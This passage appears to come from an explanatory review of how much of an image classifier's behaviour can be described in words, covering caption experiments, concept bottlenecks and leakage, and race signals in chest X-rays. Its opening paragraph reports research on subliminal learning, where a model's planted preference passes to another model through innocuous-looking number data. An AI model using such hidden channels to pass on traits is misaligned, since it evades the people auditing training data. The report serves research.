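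Hidden signals in training data can also affect language models. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) instructed a "teacher" model to favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" copy of the original model, fine-tuned on those numbers, named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Cloud and colleagues call this *subliminal learning*. An image shortcut predicts a label, and many different networks can learn it from the same pictures, but the owl preference passed reliably only between models with the same or closely matched starting weights. Cloud and colleagues note this contrast with non-robust features. Even between matched models, the effect can be fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied openly available models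 fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that trains a small addition to a model's weights. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights instead, and it usually weakened or vanished when the model's standing instructions changed between training and testing. But LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Cloud and colleagues also transferred the ability to recognise handwritten digits between small image classifiers, using random inputs that contained no digits.

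## Measuring how much lies outside words

Planted patterns and compression traces show that a classifier can depend heavily on a cue that a word-based audit would miss, but not how much of an ordinary classifier's success comes from such cues. Researchers have come closest to estimating that share by replacing pictures with captions, making a classifier base its decisions on a list of named concepts, and rebuilding a classifier's weights from words. These methods measure different things, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

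### Replacing pictures with captions

Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, trained networks to tell which of three large web collections a picture came from. YFCC comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, while CC and DataComp come from web pages in general. The task suits the question because the label identifies only the picture's source, so a network can use any difference between the collections, from what the pictures show to how they were saved.

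They trained a modern convolutional network on a million pictures from each collection, and it identified the source of 82.0% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then reduced the pictures to one kind of information at a time and trained a new network on each version. For the caption versions, they used the vision-language model LLaVA 1.5 to describe every picture and trained a text model to identify the collection from the description alone.

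The last column of the table gives the share of the original network's above-chance accuracy that each version keeps:

share = (accuracy − 33.3) / (82.0 − 33.3)

| What the new classifier received | Accuracy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures | 82.0% | 100% |
| High frequencies only | 79.2% | 94% |
| Pictures rebuilt by an autoencoder | 77.4% | 91% |
| Low frequencies only | 70.4% | 76% |
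| Long captions | 66.1% | 67% |
| Short captions | 63.8% | 63% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% | 31% |

The same fact about a picture can appear in several forms, so the shares of what the network uses that are credited to each form can overlap. A traffic light, which is more common in YFCC, appears in the caption and also leaves sharp edges in the high frequencies. If the 67% figure meant that words cover 67% of what the network uses, then high frequencies, many of which people barely see, would cover 94%, and the two shares would add up to 161%. The 67% figure therefore doesn't show that the other third lies outside words.

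Zeng and colleagues tested such overlaps directly by giving a network two versions of each picture together. Accuracy was 61.5% with only labelled boxes around the objects and 73.1% with only the objects' outlines. It was still 73.1% with both, so the boxes added nothing to the outlines. In other pairs the second version did help. For example, randomly shuffled pixels, which keep only the colours, gave 52.2% alone and 68.9% when combined with the boxes.

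The caption figure may also understate or overstate what words can convey. LLaVA 1.5 is an old captioner that leaves out a good deal, and a better one might raise the share. But a text model trained on millions of captions can pick up slight habits of wording that no reader would notice. Zeng and colleagues also showed GPT-4o 120 captions from each collection and asked it which collection new captions came from. It was right 52.9% of the time, which gives a share of 40%. That may be closer to what a person could learn from reading the captions.

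Even with perfect captions, the table would show only which features are available to a classifier, not which ones the original network relies on, because every row describes a newly trained classifier. The original network might recognise a Flickr street scene by the traffic light, by a processing trace, or by both. The accuracies on relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures have the same limit.

### Picture size as a rival explanation

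Zeng and colleagues tried to suppress traces of compression and resizing with an autoencoder, a network that squeezes each picture into a sixteenth as many numbers and then rebuilds it. Accuracy fell by only 4.6 percentage points, so they suggested that such traces matter less than content. But an autoencoder may preserve some traces. For example, a small picture that software has enlarged looks slightly blurred, and would probably still look blurred after rebuilding.

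Saleknia and Sabokrou argue that the networks mostly use marks left by resizing the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels to recognise their original size, which differs between the collections. They note that in an earlier study by Zhuang Liu and Kaiming He, who introduced this three-collection task, twenty human experts scored 45.4%, while a network with only 7,000 parameters scored 72.4%. This is surprising if the task requires understanding the pictures' content.

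They trained three networks of different designs on ordinary pictures and on two altered versions.

| Training and test pictures | ConvNeXt V2 | MViTv2 | EfficientViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Resizing residuals only | 88.5% | 89.4% | 88.9% |
| Resized in two steps | 70.9% | 68.4% | 71.6% |

A residual is made by shrinking a picture to 224 by 224, enlarging it to its original size, and subtracting the original. This leaves the detail that shrinking destroyed. For ConvNeXt V2, the residuals' share of above-chance accuracy is 108%, so the share can't be a fraction of what the ordinary network used. The residuals emphasise size by design, because a large photograph loses much more detail than a small one. They also keep some content, since the lost detail includes the edges of objects.

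In the two-step version, they shrank each picture to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, which should make the marks left by resizing more alike. Accuracy dropped by 13 to 18 points. But shrinking also removes three quarters of the pixels, and with them small objects, lettering and faces, so some of the drop would have occurred even if all the originals had been the same size. Drawing samples with matching sizes from the three collections would separate the effect of resizing marks from the effect of lost detail, much as Grommelt and colleagues did for detectors of generated images.

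The most direct evidence that the networks rely on image size comes from pictures with no content. Saleknia and Sabokrou generated meaningless textures and gave them to the networks trained on ordinary pictures. The networks assigned 75 to 83% of the 100-by-100 textures to DataComp, which has many pictures of about that size. They assigned only 23 to 26% of the 640-by-640 textures to DataComp and about half to CC, where that size is common. But a texture has no content to compete with the size cue, so the experiment doesn't show how much size matters when the picture is a real street scene.

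Their own estimate of how much the collections differ in content involved no training on the collection labels. They turned each picture into a vector with DINOv2, a self-supervised encoder, sorted the vectors into three clusters, and matched the clusters to the collections as well as possible. This assigned 47.0% of pictures to the right collection. The same procedure recovered the ten classes of CIFAR-10 with 81.8% accuracy, so it can find differences in content when they are large.

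Clustering could easily miss smaller differences. Suppose two collections contain the same mix of people, landscapes and products, but the shop signs are German in one and French in the other. Clustering would separate the people from the landscapes and do no better than chance at telling the collections apart, even though the difference is easy to describe. The figure also depends on the method. It falls to 40.0% without a step that simplifies the vectors before clustering.

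A linear probe trained with labels on the same DINOv2 vectors reached 66.9%. Saleknia and Sabokrou reply that a probe picks up any detectable trace. They enlarged DataComp pictures with software that adds plausible detail, then tested whether each method could separate the originals from the enlarged copies. Although the content was the same, the probe was right 76.6% of the time and clustering 50.0%. This is a fair objection to reading the probe's score as a measure of content, but it doesn't show that clustering detects all the content there is.

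Content accounts for about 27% of above-chance accuracy when measured by clustering, and about 67% when measured by captions. Picture size does not easily explain the caption result, because a resized photograph of a street still gets a caption about a street, though a captioner may describe small, blurred pictures more vaguely. The content of the pictures must therefore reveal the source fairly often, and the marks of resizing do too. Zeng and colleagues showed that one of these kinds of cue is available, and Saleknia and Sabokrou showed that the other is, but neither team measured how much a network relies on each in ordinary photographs.

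### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A *concept bottleneck* is a classifier that scores a list of named concepts and then predicts from those scores alone. To identify a bird, it might score "curved beak" at 0.9 and "red wing" at 0.1, then use those scores to predict the species. If it does as well as an unrestricted classifier, the named concepts appear to be sufficient. If it does worse, one could take the gap as an estimate of how much lies outside words.

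*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) compared bottlenecks with a linear probe on the same image encoder. The language model GPT-3 wrote the concept lists. On a 100-class part of ImageNet, the bottleneck scored 82.3% and the probe 91.3%. Training the bottleneck to imitate the probe raised its score to 85.5%. On Places365, a collection of 365 kinds of scene, the bottleneck scored 33.6% without this training and 35.4% with it, while the probe scored 47.3%.

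These gaps of 6 to 14 points depend on the models used. With a stronger encoder and a different model to supply the concept scores, the bottleneck reached 96.1% on the ImageNet classes and the probe 96.6%. This half-point gap may understate how much lies outside words, because a concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't convey, which researchers call *leakage*.

A simple case shows how far this can go. Suppose an encoder reduces each picture to two numbers, *a* and *b*, and a bottleneck computes a "striped" score of *a* + *b* and a "furry" score of *a* − *b*. Its final layer can add the scores and halve the result to recover *a*, or subtract and halve to recover *b*. It has lost nothing, so it can be as accurate as a classifier that receives *a* and *b* directly, whatever the scores are called. In general, if both steps are linear, the prediction is

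*W*₂(*W*₁*z*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*z*

where *z* is the encoder's vector and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the two sets of weights. With a long enough list of concepts, this is just an ordinary linear classifier. Tapli and colleagues found that such bottlenecks scored over 85% on the ImageNet classes when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from an article on Roman law.

Adding a nonlinear step made the choice of words matter, and using random strings then lowered accuracy by about 25 points. Accuracy with these meaningless concepts was still roughly 60%, where guessing would give 1%. Measuring a gap therefore requires a second comparison, with a nonsense list of the same length.

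CLIP can label a picture by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a waffle". Earlier work improved its accuracy by adding descriptions from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape". *Waffling around for Performance* (Roth, Kim and colleagues, 2023) replaced these descriptions with random words and characters. Average accuracy over eight tests was 57.34% with the plain phrases, 58.56% with the GPT-3 descriptions and 58.57% with the random text.

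Every phrase still contained the class name, so the model didn't identify the waffle from nonsense alone. But the result shows that a gain from adding descriptions is poor evidence that the model uses their meaning. Roth and colleagues attribute much of the gain to averaging over several versions of a phrase. Real descriptions did seem to help a little when the phrases already contained random words and a broad category such as "food". Adding the GPT-3 descriptions to those phrases raised the average from 59.47% to 60.21%.

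### Where a bottleneck's extra accuracy comes from

The most thorough audit of leakage uses CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species in which people have marked attributes such as beak shape and wing colour. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on these annotations alone. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while a standard concept bottleneck using the same 112 attributes identified 72.6%.

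Some of the extra 35 points may be legitimate. The annotations record only whether an attribute is present, while a network can detect how curved a beak is. Also, only one person annotated each picture, and sometimes made mistakes. For these reasons, Saralajew and colleagues don't treat 37.5% as an upper limit.

But the standard training labels also make leakage easier. They give every picture of a species the same attributes, even if the bird's legs are hidden behind a branch, and they disagree with the picture-by-picture annotations about 18% of the time. A network that recognises the species in any way can therefore predict all the attributes without detecting each one.

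To test for this, Saralajew and colleagues limited how much of a picture each concept score could use, then predicted the species from the scores. Species accuracy was 72% with an ordinary network, 43% when each score used a patch of 33 by 33 pixels, and 16% with patches of 9 by 9. Small patches also make the attributes harder to recognise, so leakage doesn't explain the whole drop. With the 33 by 33 patches, however, accuracy on the attributes fell only from 95.8% to 90.4%.

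Even these local scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. Scores for body, wing and tail attributes tended to peak on the head, which is especially useful for recognising the species. Another type of bottleneck keeps a longer internal vector for each concept. In that type, blurring the relevant body part lowered the concept's score by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases.

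A score called "brown wing" can carry information about the shape of the head or about a faint pattern that nobody has named. When it does, the gap between the bottleneck and an unrestricted classifier understates how much lies outside words. If an unrestricted classifier scored 80% on these birds, the gap would be 7 points measured against the bottleneck and 42 points measured against the human annotations. The 7-point gap leaves out the information that leaked through the scores, while the 42-point gap includes the annotators' errors and omissions, which aren't limits of language.

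Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, sets out definitions that make the problem precise. They use mutual information, written *I*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A concept score leaks information about the label if

*I*(score; label) > *I*(true concept; label)

and a list of concepts is complete if

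*I*(label; picture | concepts) ≈ 0

The second quantity is how much information the picture still gives about the label once every concept's true value is known. It is probably the best existing definition of what lies outside a given list of words. Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, because that would require knowing the best possible prediction from the pixels. It describes the data, so it concerns what information is available.

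Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is beneficial because real lists are almost always incomplete. A model restricted to a list without "scales", for example, would struggle to recognise reptiles. This is a good reason to allow leakage when building a useful model, but measuring what the list omits still requires a bottleneck that doesn't leak.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes two ways to check whether a model's predictions depend on what its concepts mean. The first is to shuffle the concept labels among the training pictures, so that "striped" is attached to pictures at random, and retrain the model. If the predictions depend on the concepts' meanings, accuracy should fall to chance. The second is to replace the model's concept scores with the true values, which should improve its predictions. This replacement made predictions much worse for one widely used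 design, which gets its concept scores from an automatic procedure without human labels.

### Hybrids with a side channel

Some models combine named concepts with a *side channel*, a set of unnamed numbers computed from the picture and used in the final prediction. Switching the side channel off and counting how many predictions change seems to be a simple way to measure its influence. *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) defines a score on this basis, the share of pictures whose prediction stays the same when the side channel no longer depends on the picture.

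Models trained only for accuracy scored low, meaning they relied heavily on the side channel. They did so even when adding two handwritten digits, a task that did not require the side channel because the named concepts were the digits themselves. When Debot and Marra penalised use of the side channel during training, the more flexible models solved the task almost entirely through the concepts.

They also trained models to predict whether a celebrity looks young. The best models with and without the penalty differed in accuracy by only 0.2 points. Without the penalty, many of the largest weights belonged to unnamed numbers, but adding it shifted them to concepts such as grey hair. Two models can therefore be almost equally accurate yet rely on unnamed information to very different degrees, so comparing their accuracies can't measure that reliance.

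The side channel can also carry things that are easy to name. Suppose a label applies when exactly one of two concepts is present. A linear final layer can't compute this from two separate scores, so the model may use the side channel to represent "the first without the second". Switching it off would then overstate how much lies outside words. An incomplete concept list has the same effect, because a feature that GPT-3 omitted may still be easy to describe.

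### Rebuilding a classifier's weights from words

Captions and bottlenecks both require a new classifier. Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023), in *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, instead worked from the weights of an existing one. They trained linear classifiers on CLIP's image vectors to separate malignant from benign skin lesions and breast masses. Because CLIP places words in the same space as pictures, they could then look for the weighted sum of word vectors closest to the classifier's weights:

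β ≈ *c*₁*w*₁ + *c*₂*w*₂ + … + *c*₁₄*w*₁₄

Here β is the list of the classifier's weights, each *w* is the vector of an adjective such as "round" or "coarse", and each *c* is the amount of that adjective in the mixture.

The closest mixture had a cosine similarity to the true weights of 0.11 for breast masses and 0.10 for skin lesions. In a least-squares fit, the squared cosine is the share of the weights' squared length that the words recover. Here that share is about 1%, which might suggest that 99% of each classifier lies outside words.

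The length of the word list largely determines this figure. CLIP models with the type of encoder that Agarwal and colleagues used have vectors of 512 or 768 numbers, so 14 random directions would recover about 2 to 3% of the squared length on average (14/768 or 14/512). The adjectives did no better. With 768 independent word vectors, one could recover 100% of a 768-number vector, even if the words were nonsense. As with bottlenecks, the result means little without a comparison list of random words.

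Squared length also ignores how much pictures vary. Suppose a classifier has two weights, 1 for a direction that the word "dark" captures and 10 for a direction with no name. The word accounts for 1/101 of the squared length, or about 1%. But if pictures vary much more along the named direction, with a standard deviation of 10 compared with 0.1, that direction typically moves the classifier's score by about 1 × 10 = 10, and the unnamed one moves it by about 10 × 0.1 = 1. If the two vary independently, the word explains 100/101 of the variance in the score, or about 99%, and the unnamed direction would matter mainly to an attacker.

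Agarwal and colleagues also ran a study that comes closer to testing whether the features can be described. They asked people without medical training to sort 50 skin lesions, first unaided and then with the top three words for each class. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, while the classifier scored about 76.5%, so people given the words achieved about 45% of its improvement over chance. With breast masses, the words didn't raise people's accuracy above chance. At most twelve people took part, and the study compared their answers with the diagnosis. Measuring how much of the classifier the words convey would require asking people to predict its answers, including the wrong ones.

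The same weights can help an auditor find a shortcut without any misclassified pictures. Doctors often mark suspicious lesions with ink, and when Agarwal and colleagues added "marker" to the list for skin lesions, it received a weight of 0.11 towards "malignant", about as large as those of the top adjectives for that class. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) automates the search by ranking keywords from captions according to how much more strongly they match one class's weights than the others'.

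For a CLIP model trained on ImageNet, the method linked "firemen" to the class "fire truck". In a test of this link on generated pictures, the model recognised the peafowl in every picture that showed one alone. When the pictures also included firemen, it recognised the peafowl in only 5.3% of them and labelled 93.4% "fire truck". This is strong evidence that the model relies on a describable cue. But like other caption-based tools, the method would probably miss a compression cue, and its ranked list of keywords doesn't show how much of the classifier's behaviour they leave unexplained.

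### One classifier, several shares

Even with perfect control over the pictures, the share would depend on the method. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by two cues that always agree in ordinary pictures. One is the background, indoors or outdoors, which is easy to describe, and the other is a fine pattern that nobody can describe. The classifier adds up a score and answers "cat" if the total is positive:

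score = 3 × background + 4 × pattern + everything else

Each cue is +1 if it points to a cat, −1 if it points to a dog, and 0 if removed. "Everything else" is a random number between −5 and 5, with all values equally likely whatever the label.

For an ordinary cat, the two cues together contribute 7, which always outweighs "everything else", so accuracy is 100%. Removing both cues lowers accuracy to 50%. With only the background, the classifier is right whenever "everything else" is above −3, which happens 80% of the time. With only the pattern, it is right 90% of the time. If the background indicates a cat and the pattern indicates a dog, the cues add up to −1, and the classifier follows the background 40% of the time.

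| Method | Background | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Train a new classifier on this cue alone | 100% | 100% |
| Keep only this cue in the existing classifier | 60% | 80% |
| Remove this cue and measure the loss | 20% | 40% |
| Set the cues in conflict | 40% | 60% |

The first three rows give shares of the 50 percentage points of accuracy above chance, and the last gives how often the classifier follows each cue. The describable share is 100%, 60%, 20% or 40%, depending on the row, and all four figures are correct. The caption experiments correspond to the first row, where each cue looks fully sufficient because it predicts the label perfectly.

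It is clearer to sort the pictures by which cues are needed to classify them correctly. Half would be classified correctly without either cue. Among the rest, either cue is enough for 60%, the pattern is enough but the other cue is not for 20%, and both are needed for the remaining 20%. These shares add up, but they can't be reduced to one number for what words can describe and another for everything else.

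The choice of method matters in practice. An engineer who learns about the background and removes it will still see 90% accuracy and may think the problem is solved. If new photographs come from a source where the pattern is reversed, a cat without its background scores −4 plus whatever the other features contribute, and accuracy falls to 10%.

### What an adequate measurement would require

To measure how much a trained classifier relies on each kind of feature, an experimenter would have to leave the classifier unchanged and alter its input. Each picture would need at least four versions: one with both describable and indescribable features, one with only the describable ones, one with only the indescribable ones, and one with neither. A fifth version, with the two kinds in conflict, would show what happens when one kind's correlation with the label reverses in new data.

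Making these versions is the hardest part. Software that redraws a background usually changes fine detail elsewhere in the picture and leaves traces. The experimenter would also have to redraw pictures without changing anything describable, to see how many predictions change because of the redrawing alone. Removing features can also make a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the experiment would need control edits that change the picture about as much but leave those features intact.

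The measurement would also need a test of whether a feature can be described. A feature would pass if readers, given a description of it, could sort new pictures with an accuracy set in advance. Because their accuracy depends on their expertise, researchers would have to specify who the readers were. The result would also hold only for the descriptions people had tried. A feature that failed the test might still have a good description that nobody had tried, so the measured share outside words would tend to be too high.

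If the method uses word vectors or concept scores, the experimenter should repeat the procedure with random words and with shuffled labels, and count only accuracy above these baselines as evidence that words can describe the feature. The experimenter would also have to choose test pictures that match a particular use.

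## Finding features without words and naming them afterwards

If an engineer suspects that an image classifier relies on something no caption mentions, it may be enough to change one physical property of the images, see whether the predictions change, and look for a description afterwards. The engineer doesn't need to measure everything that words don't describe.

### Changing the picture first

The cat-and-dog classifier recognises 96% of the cats saved at JPEG quality 60 and 40% of the clean ones. Suppose an engineer resaves the 100 clean cat pictures at quality 60, and the classifier now recognises 94 of them. To check that the saving software has no other effect, the engineer also resaves them at quality 98, and the classifier still recognises about 40. The engineer then resaves the clean dogs at quality 60, and the classifier labels many of them as cats. These results show that the classifier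 relies on compression, and the engineer got them without captions or a word list.

For an engineer, the operation already describes the feature, much as a list of frequencies describes a frequency shortcut. Other readers need a description they can apply by looking at a picture. On new pictures, they should be able to use it to pick out the altered copies, and changing only the described property should change the predictions.

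A description can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Someone comparing the resaved cats with the originals might describe the resaved ones as "slightly blurry", and readers can sort pictures by blur. But an ordinary blurring filter doesn't round off the wave strengths in 8-by-8 blocks, so blurring the clean cats may not change any predictions. "Saved at quality 60" identifies the right change, but most readers can't see it.

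This procedure finds only properties that somebody thinks to change, but the common operations (compressing, resizing, blurring, sharpening, recolouring, cropping and filtering) are few enough for an engineer to try them all. Redundancy is a harder problem, because if several cues carry the same information, removing any one of them may change very little. Researchers ran into this problem when they tried to explain how networks recognise a patient's race from an X-ray.

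### Race in chest X-rays

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) found that ordinary neural networks can tell a patient's race from a medical image, which radiologists widely believe they can't do themselves. The researchers used self-reported race and treated race as a social rather than biological category. Their three main collections of chest X-rays each covered more than 50,000 patients.

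For Black patients, the networks' AUROC was 0.94 to 0.99 on new X-rays from the collection they had trained on and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two collections. Guessing would score 0.5. Networks trained on other kinds of image scored up to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

The researchers then looked for an ordinary explanation. They tried to predict race from facts about the patients that might differ between groups, and they altered the X-rays to remove possible cues.

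| Information available | AUROC for race |
|---|---|
| Full chest X-ray | 0.94–0.99 |
| Body-mass index alone | 0.52–0.55 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57–0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |
| X-ray with the brightest areas, such as bone, clipped | 0.94–0.96 |
| X-ray with added noise | 0.74–0.80 |
| Blurred X-ray | 0.64–0.72 |

Frequency filters didn't isolate the cue either. Networks still did well after a low-pass filter removed most of the fine detail, and their scores dropped substantially only when the pictures were very blurred. They also did well with the broad shapes removed, even when the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the picture was an X-ray. Pictures of 160 by 160 pixels were enough for an AUROC above 0.95, and some information remained at 4 by 4.

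Gichoya and colleagues divided the X-rays into a 3-by-3 grid. Removing any one square made little difference to how well race could be predicted, and in most cases a single square was enough to predict it almost as well as the whole picture. They concluded that they could not isolate the features responsible by location, spatial frequency or the patient characteristics they tested.

Because the filtering experiments used networks trained on filtered X-rays, they show only that high and low frequencies each contain information about race. A network trained on unfiltered X-rays might use just one of these sources.

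One of their results fits less well with the claim that disease doesn't explain the signal. A network trained on data with equal disease distributions scored 0.75, well below the others. Equalising the data may have left fewer pictures to learn from, so the lower score doesn't prove that the other networks relied on disease. They still could have, even though disease labels alone scored low, because a network can also detect how severe a disease is, which the labels don't record.

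### How much the recording settings explain

A later study by Lotter (2024) traced part of the signal to the way hospitals take X-rays. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2026) describes technical settings as major contributors, including the view, which is the position from which the machine takes the picture. The beam usually enters a standing patient through the back, but it usually enters a patient in bed through the front, which makes the heart look larger. If patients of one race more often have X-rays taken in bed, the view helps predict race.

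The view is easy to name, and hospitals often record it. Lotter also reported that reducing the influence of recording settings made models less likely to miss disease in some groups of patients. The procedure worked as intended here, since people could name a setting that accounted for part of an unexplained signal and then correct for it.

Gichoya and colleagues had found that networks trained on X-rays from a single type of equipment or a single hospital could still predict race. Differences between machines therefore probably don't explain the whole signal. But staff can choose different settings on the same equipment, so this result doesn't contradict Lotter's finding.

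Some of the signal remains even in X-rays of one general type. Sutariya and Petersen used only frontal X-rays, which can be taken from the front or the back, and kept one per patient. They trained a network to diagnose diseases, then left it unchanged and trained a small classifier to predict race from its output. They tried three ways of preparing the X-rays. The table gives AUROC on the original collection from Boston and a second one from Stanford.

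| Preparation | Race, Boston | Race, Stanford | Diagnosis, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Area outside the lungs masked | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.696 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Local contrast evened out | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the race score at Stanford and hardly affected diagnosis, but it didn't lower the score in Boston. After cropping, the network's output may therefore still contain about as much information about race as before, but in a form that transfers less well between hospitals.

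These race scores are far below the roughly 0.97 that Gichoya and colleagues reported, but the difference doesn't measure how much of the signal the recording settings explain. The earlier networks were trained to recognise race, while this one was trained to diagnose disease, and its output contained only whatever racial information happened to remain. The two studies also grouped patients differently.

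The lower scores are more informative about whether diagnostic models use race. Gichoya and colleagues wrote that models appear to use their ability to recognise race when they produce different results for different groups. Sutariya and Petersen cite contrary evidence from Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found that diagnostic models encoded race about as much as a network trained only on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Glocker's team also found that differences in missed diagnoses tended to disappear once they accounted for age, sex and disease. A direct test would change only the racial signal in an X-ray, which requires isolating that signal first.

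### Whether the signal travels

Gichoya and colleagues took their chest X-rays from three American sources. *Lost in Translation* (2026) took classifiers trained on American chest X-rays and tested them on seven collections from other countries. Classifiers for age and sex generalised well, but those for race did not. Race classifiers would generalise poorly if they relied on American hospital practices, or on differences in health and living conditions specific to the United States. But racial categories also mean different things in different countries, so a classifier could fail abroad even if it responded to a stable feature of the body.

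*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports a similar difference for ultrasound videos of the heart. Networks predicted age and sex accurately across institutions, but their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the networks predicted race indirectly, by recognising known characteristics that differ between groups. If the same is true of X-rays, the racial signal may be a mixture of many small cues, several of which have names. No single description would then cover the signal, and an auditor would do better to look for the individual cues.

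A model trained with text can carry the signal too. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* found that a chest X-ray model encoded much more information about race than radiologists could read from the same pictures. The model also missed disease more often in Black patients and some other groups. A word-based auditor that used such a model's vectors would therefore have access to information about race that a radiologist could not have described from the pictures.

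### Generated pictures that exaggerate a cue

Networks can also predict a patient's sex from photographs of the retina. Gichoya and colleagues mention this alongside earlier predictions of age, high blood pressure and smoking from the same kind of photograph. Sex may be a better test than race of whether people can name the feature a network uses, because the American chest X-ray classifiers for sex still worked abroad, which suggests that they used something fairly stable. But a high score on retinal photographs doesn't show whether the network used the blood vessels, the colour or something about the camera.

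One way to find out is to generate a *counterfactual image*, an altered copy of a picture that changes the classifier's output. StylEx, introduced by Oran Lang and colleagues in 2021, produces such images by changing visible attributes. *CheXplaining in Style* (2022) adapted StylEx to chest X-rays. The adapted method combines the classifier with an encoder, which converts a real X-ray into a set of numbers, and a generator, which turns those numbers back into an X-ray. The classifier stays fixed while the generator learns to produce realistic X-rays that match the classifier's outputs.

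Researchers can then change one of the generator's numbers at a time, produce a new picture and run the classifier on it. If changing one number makes the heart larger and changes the classifier's output from "healthy" to "diseased", the classifier may rely on heart size. They can also change the number more than usual, so that a difference too slight to notice becomes obvious.

If *x* is the original picture and *C* the classifier, the aim is to find a picture *x̃* that is as close as possible to *x* but for which

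*C*(*x̃*) ≠ *C*(*x*)

An adversarial perturbation also meets this condition, usually while changing the picture much less. StylEx gives more useful results because its generator has learned to make realistic pictures, which rules out most faint patterns of pixel changes. This makes the results easier for people to interpret but also steers the search away from many of the features that word-based tools miss.

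*Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) applied StylEx to classifiers of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and photographs of the outside of the eye. The classifiers predicted characteristics including race, sex and high blood pressure. For each attribute StylEx found, a panel of technical, medical and social experts discussed what had changed and why it might be associated with the prediction. The researchers report that the panel found associations that technical or clinical experts would probably have missed on their own.

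Finding the feature first has an advantage over captioning, because the panel sees a change already known to affect the classifier. But the panel's name for that change is still a hypothesis. Adjusting one of the generator's numbers may change several things at once, such as the colour of the retina and the width of its vessels. If the panel writes "redder retina", someone still has to change only the colour in new photographs and check whether the prediction changes.

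The generated change may also be misleading. *TACE* (2024) objects that StylEx often changes the shape of the organ in medical images, which can introduce anatomy that matches no real condition. A counterfactual should make the smallest meaningful change. If the whole lung changes shape, an expert may name the shape even though the classifier responded to something else.

A generator also can't show a feature it can't reproduce. If the encoder and generator rebuild every cat picture without its compression damage, changing the generator's numbers will alter fur, ears and sofas, but never the cue the classifier uses. An engineer can partly check for this by running the classifier on the unaltered rebuilt pictures. If it recognises 96% of the damaged cats but only 45% of their rebuilt copies, the generator has lost something the classifier relies on. Equal scores would be less informative,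 because a generator can leave marks of its own that happen to have the same effect.

### Learning from examples

People may be able to learn a feature from examples before anyone can describe it well in words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. They extracted concepts from inside the program and found chess positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts, and all four got better at solving positions of this kind.

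This result is encouraging because AlphaZero never learned from human games, so its concepts didn't have to match any that chess players had already named. But the study had only four participants, all among the best players in the world, and they could see every piece on the board. Teaching people a compression cue by example would be harder, because they might not see the difference between two pictures. Enlarging the pictures or exaggerating the difference, as StylEx does, could help.

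An audit report could therefore use paired pictures to convey some of what a description would. A reader who studies 20 window screens that a classifier recognises and 20 that it doesn't might learn roughly which mesh matters. The reader would still have to pass the same test of sorting new pictures correctly. The examples would let somebody act on the finding, though they would not make the feature describable in the sense used here.

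*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) uses a related method. It adds new words to a language model's vocabulary, trains each one to produce a certain kind of answer, and then asks the model what the word means. Because single-word replies convey limited information, it also uses questionnaires with open-ended requests, such as asking for a plan for that kind of answer, and has a second model, Gemini, summarise the replies.

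They trained one of the words to make the model give incorrect answers. Its numerical representation started as a copy of the one for "single", a word unrelated to being wrong. When asked about the new word, the model described answers that were incorrect, so it could put at least part of the word's effect into ordinary English. Some questions did not produce a useful description.

The training method needs examples of the behaviour but no name for it, so it could perhaps be used for an image feature. A researcher could give a vision-language model pictures that a classifier gets right and wrong, train a new word to separate them, and ask the model to explain the word. The explanation might fail even if the word works, because a language model can receive information about an image that it can't express. In the model built on mPLUG-Owl2 that learned to name distortions, the image encoder,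 which training left unchanged, already passed on much of the information that the language model couldn't express before training.

### Translating internal activity into text

A newer approach tries to describe everything a model represents at one moment. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called *activations*. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn an activation into a written description and a second copy to turn the description back into the activation. The second copy receives only the description, so it can reconstruct the activation only if the description contains enough information.

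They measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always predicting the average activation, and a score of 1 means it is perfect. After initial training on summaries of the text, the pair scored about 0.3 to 0.4. Further training that rewarded accurate reconstruction raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

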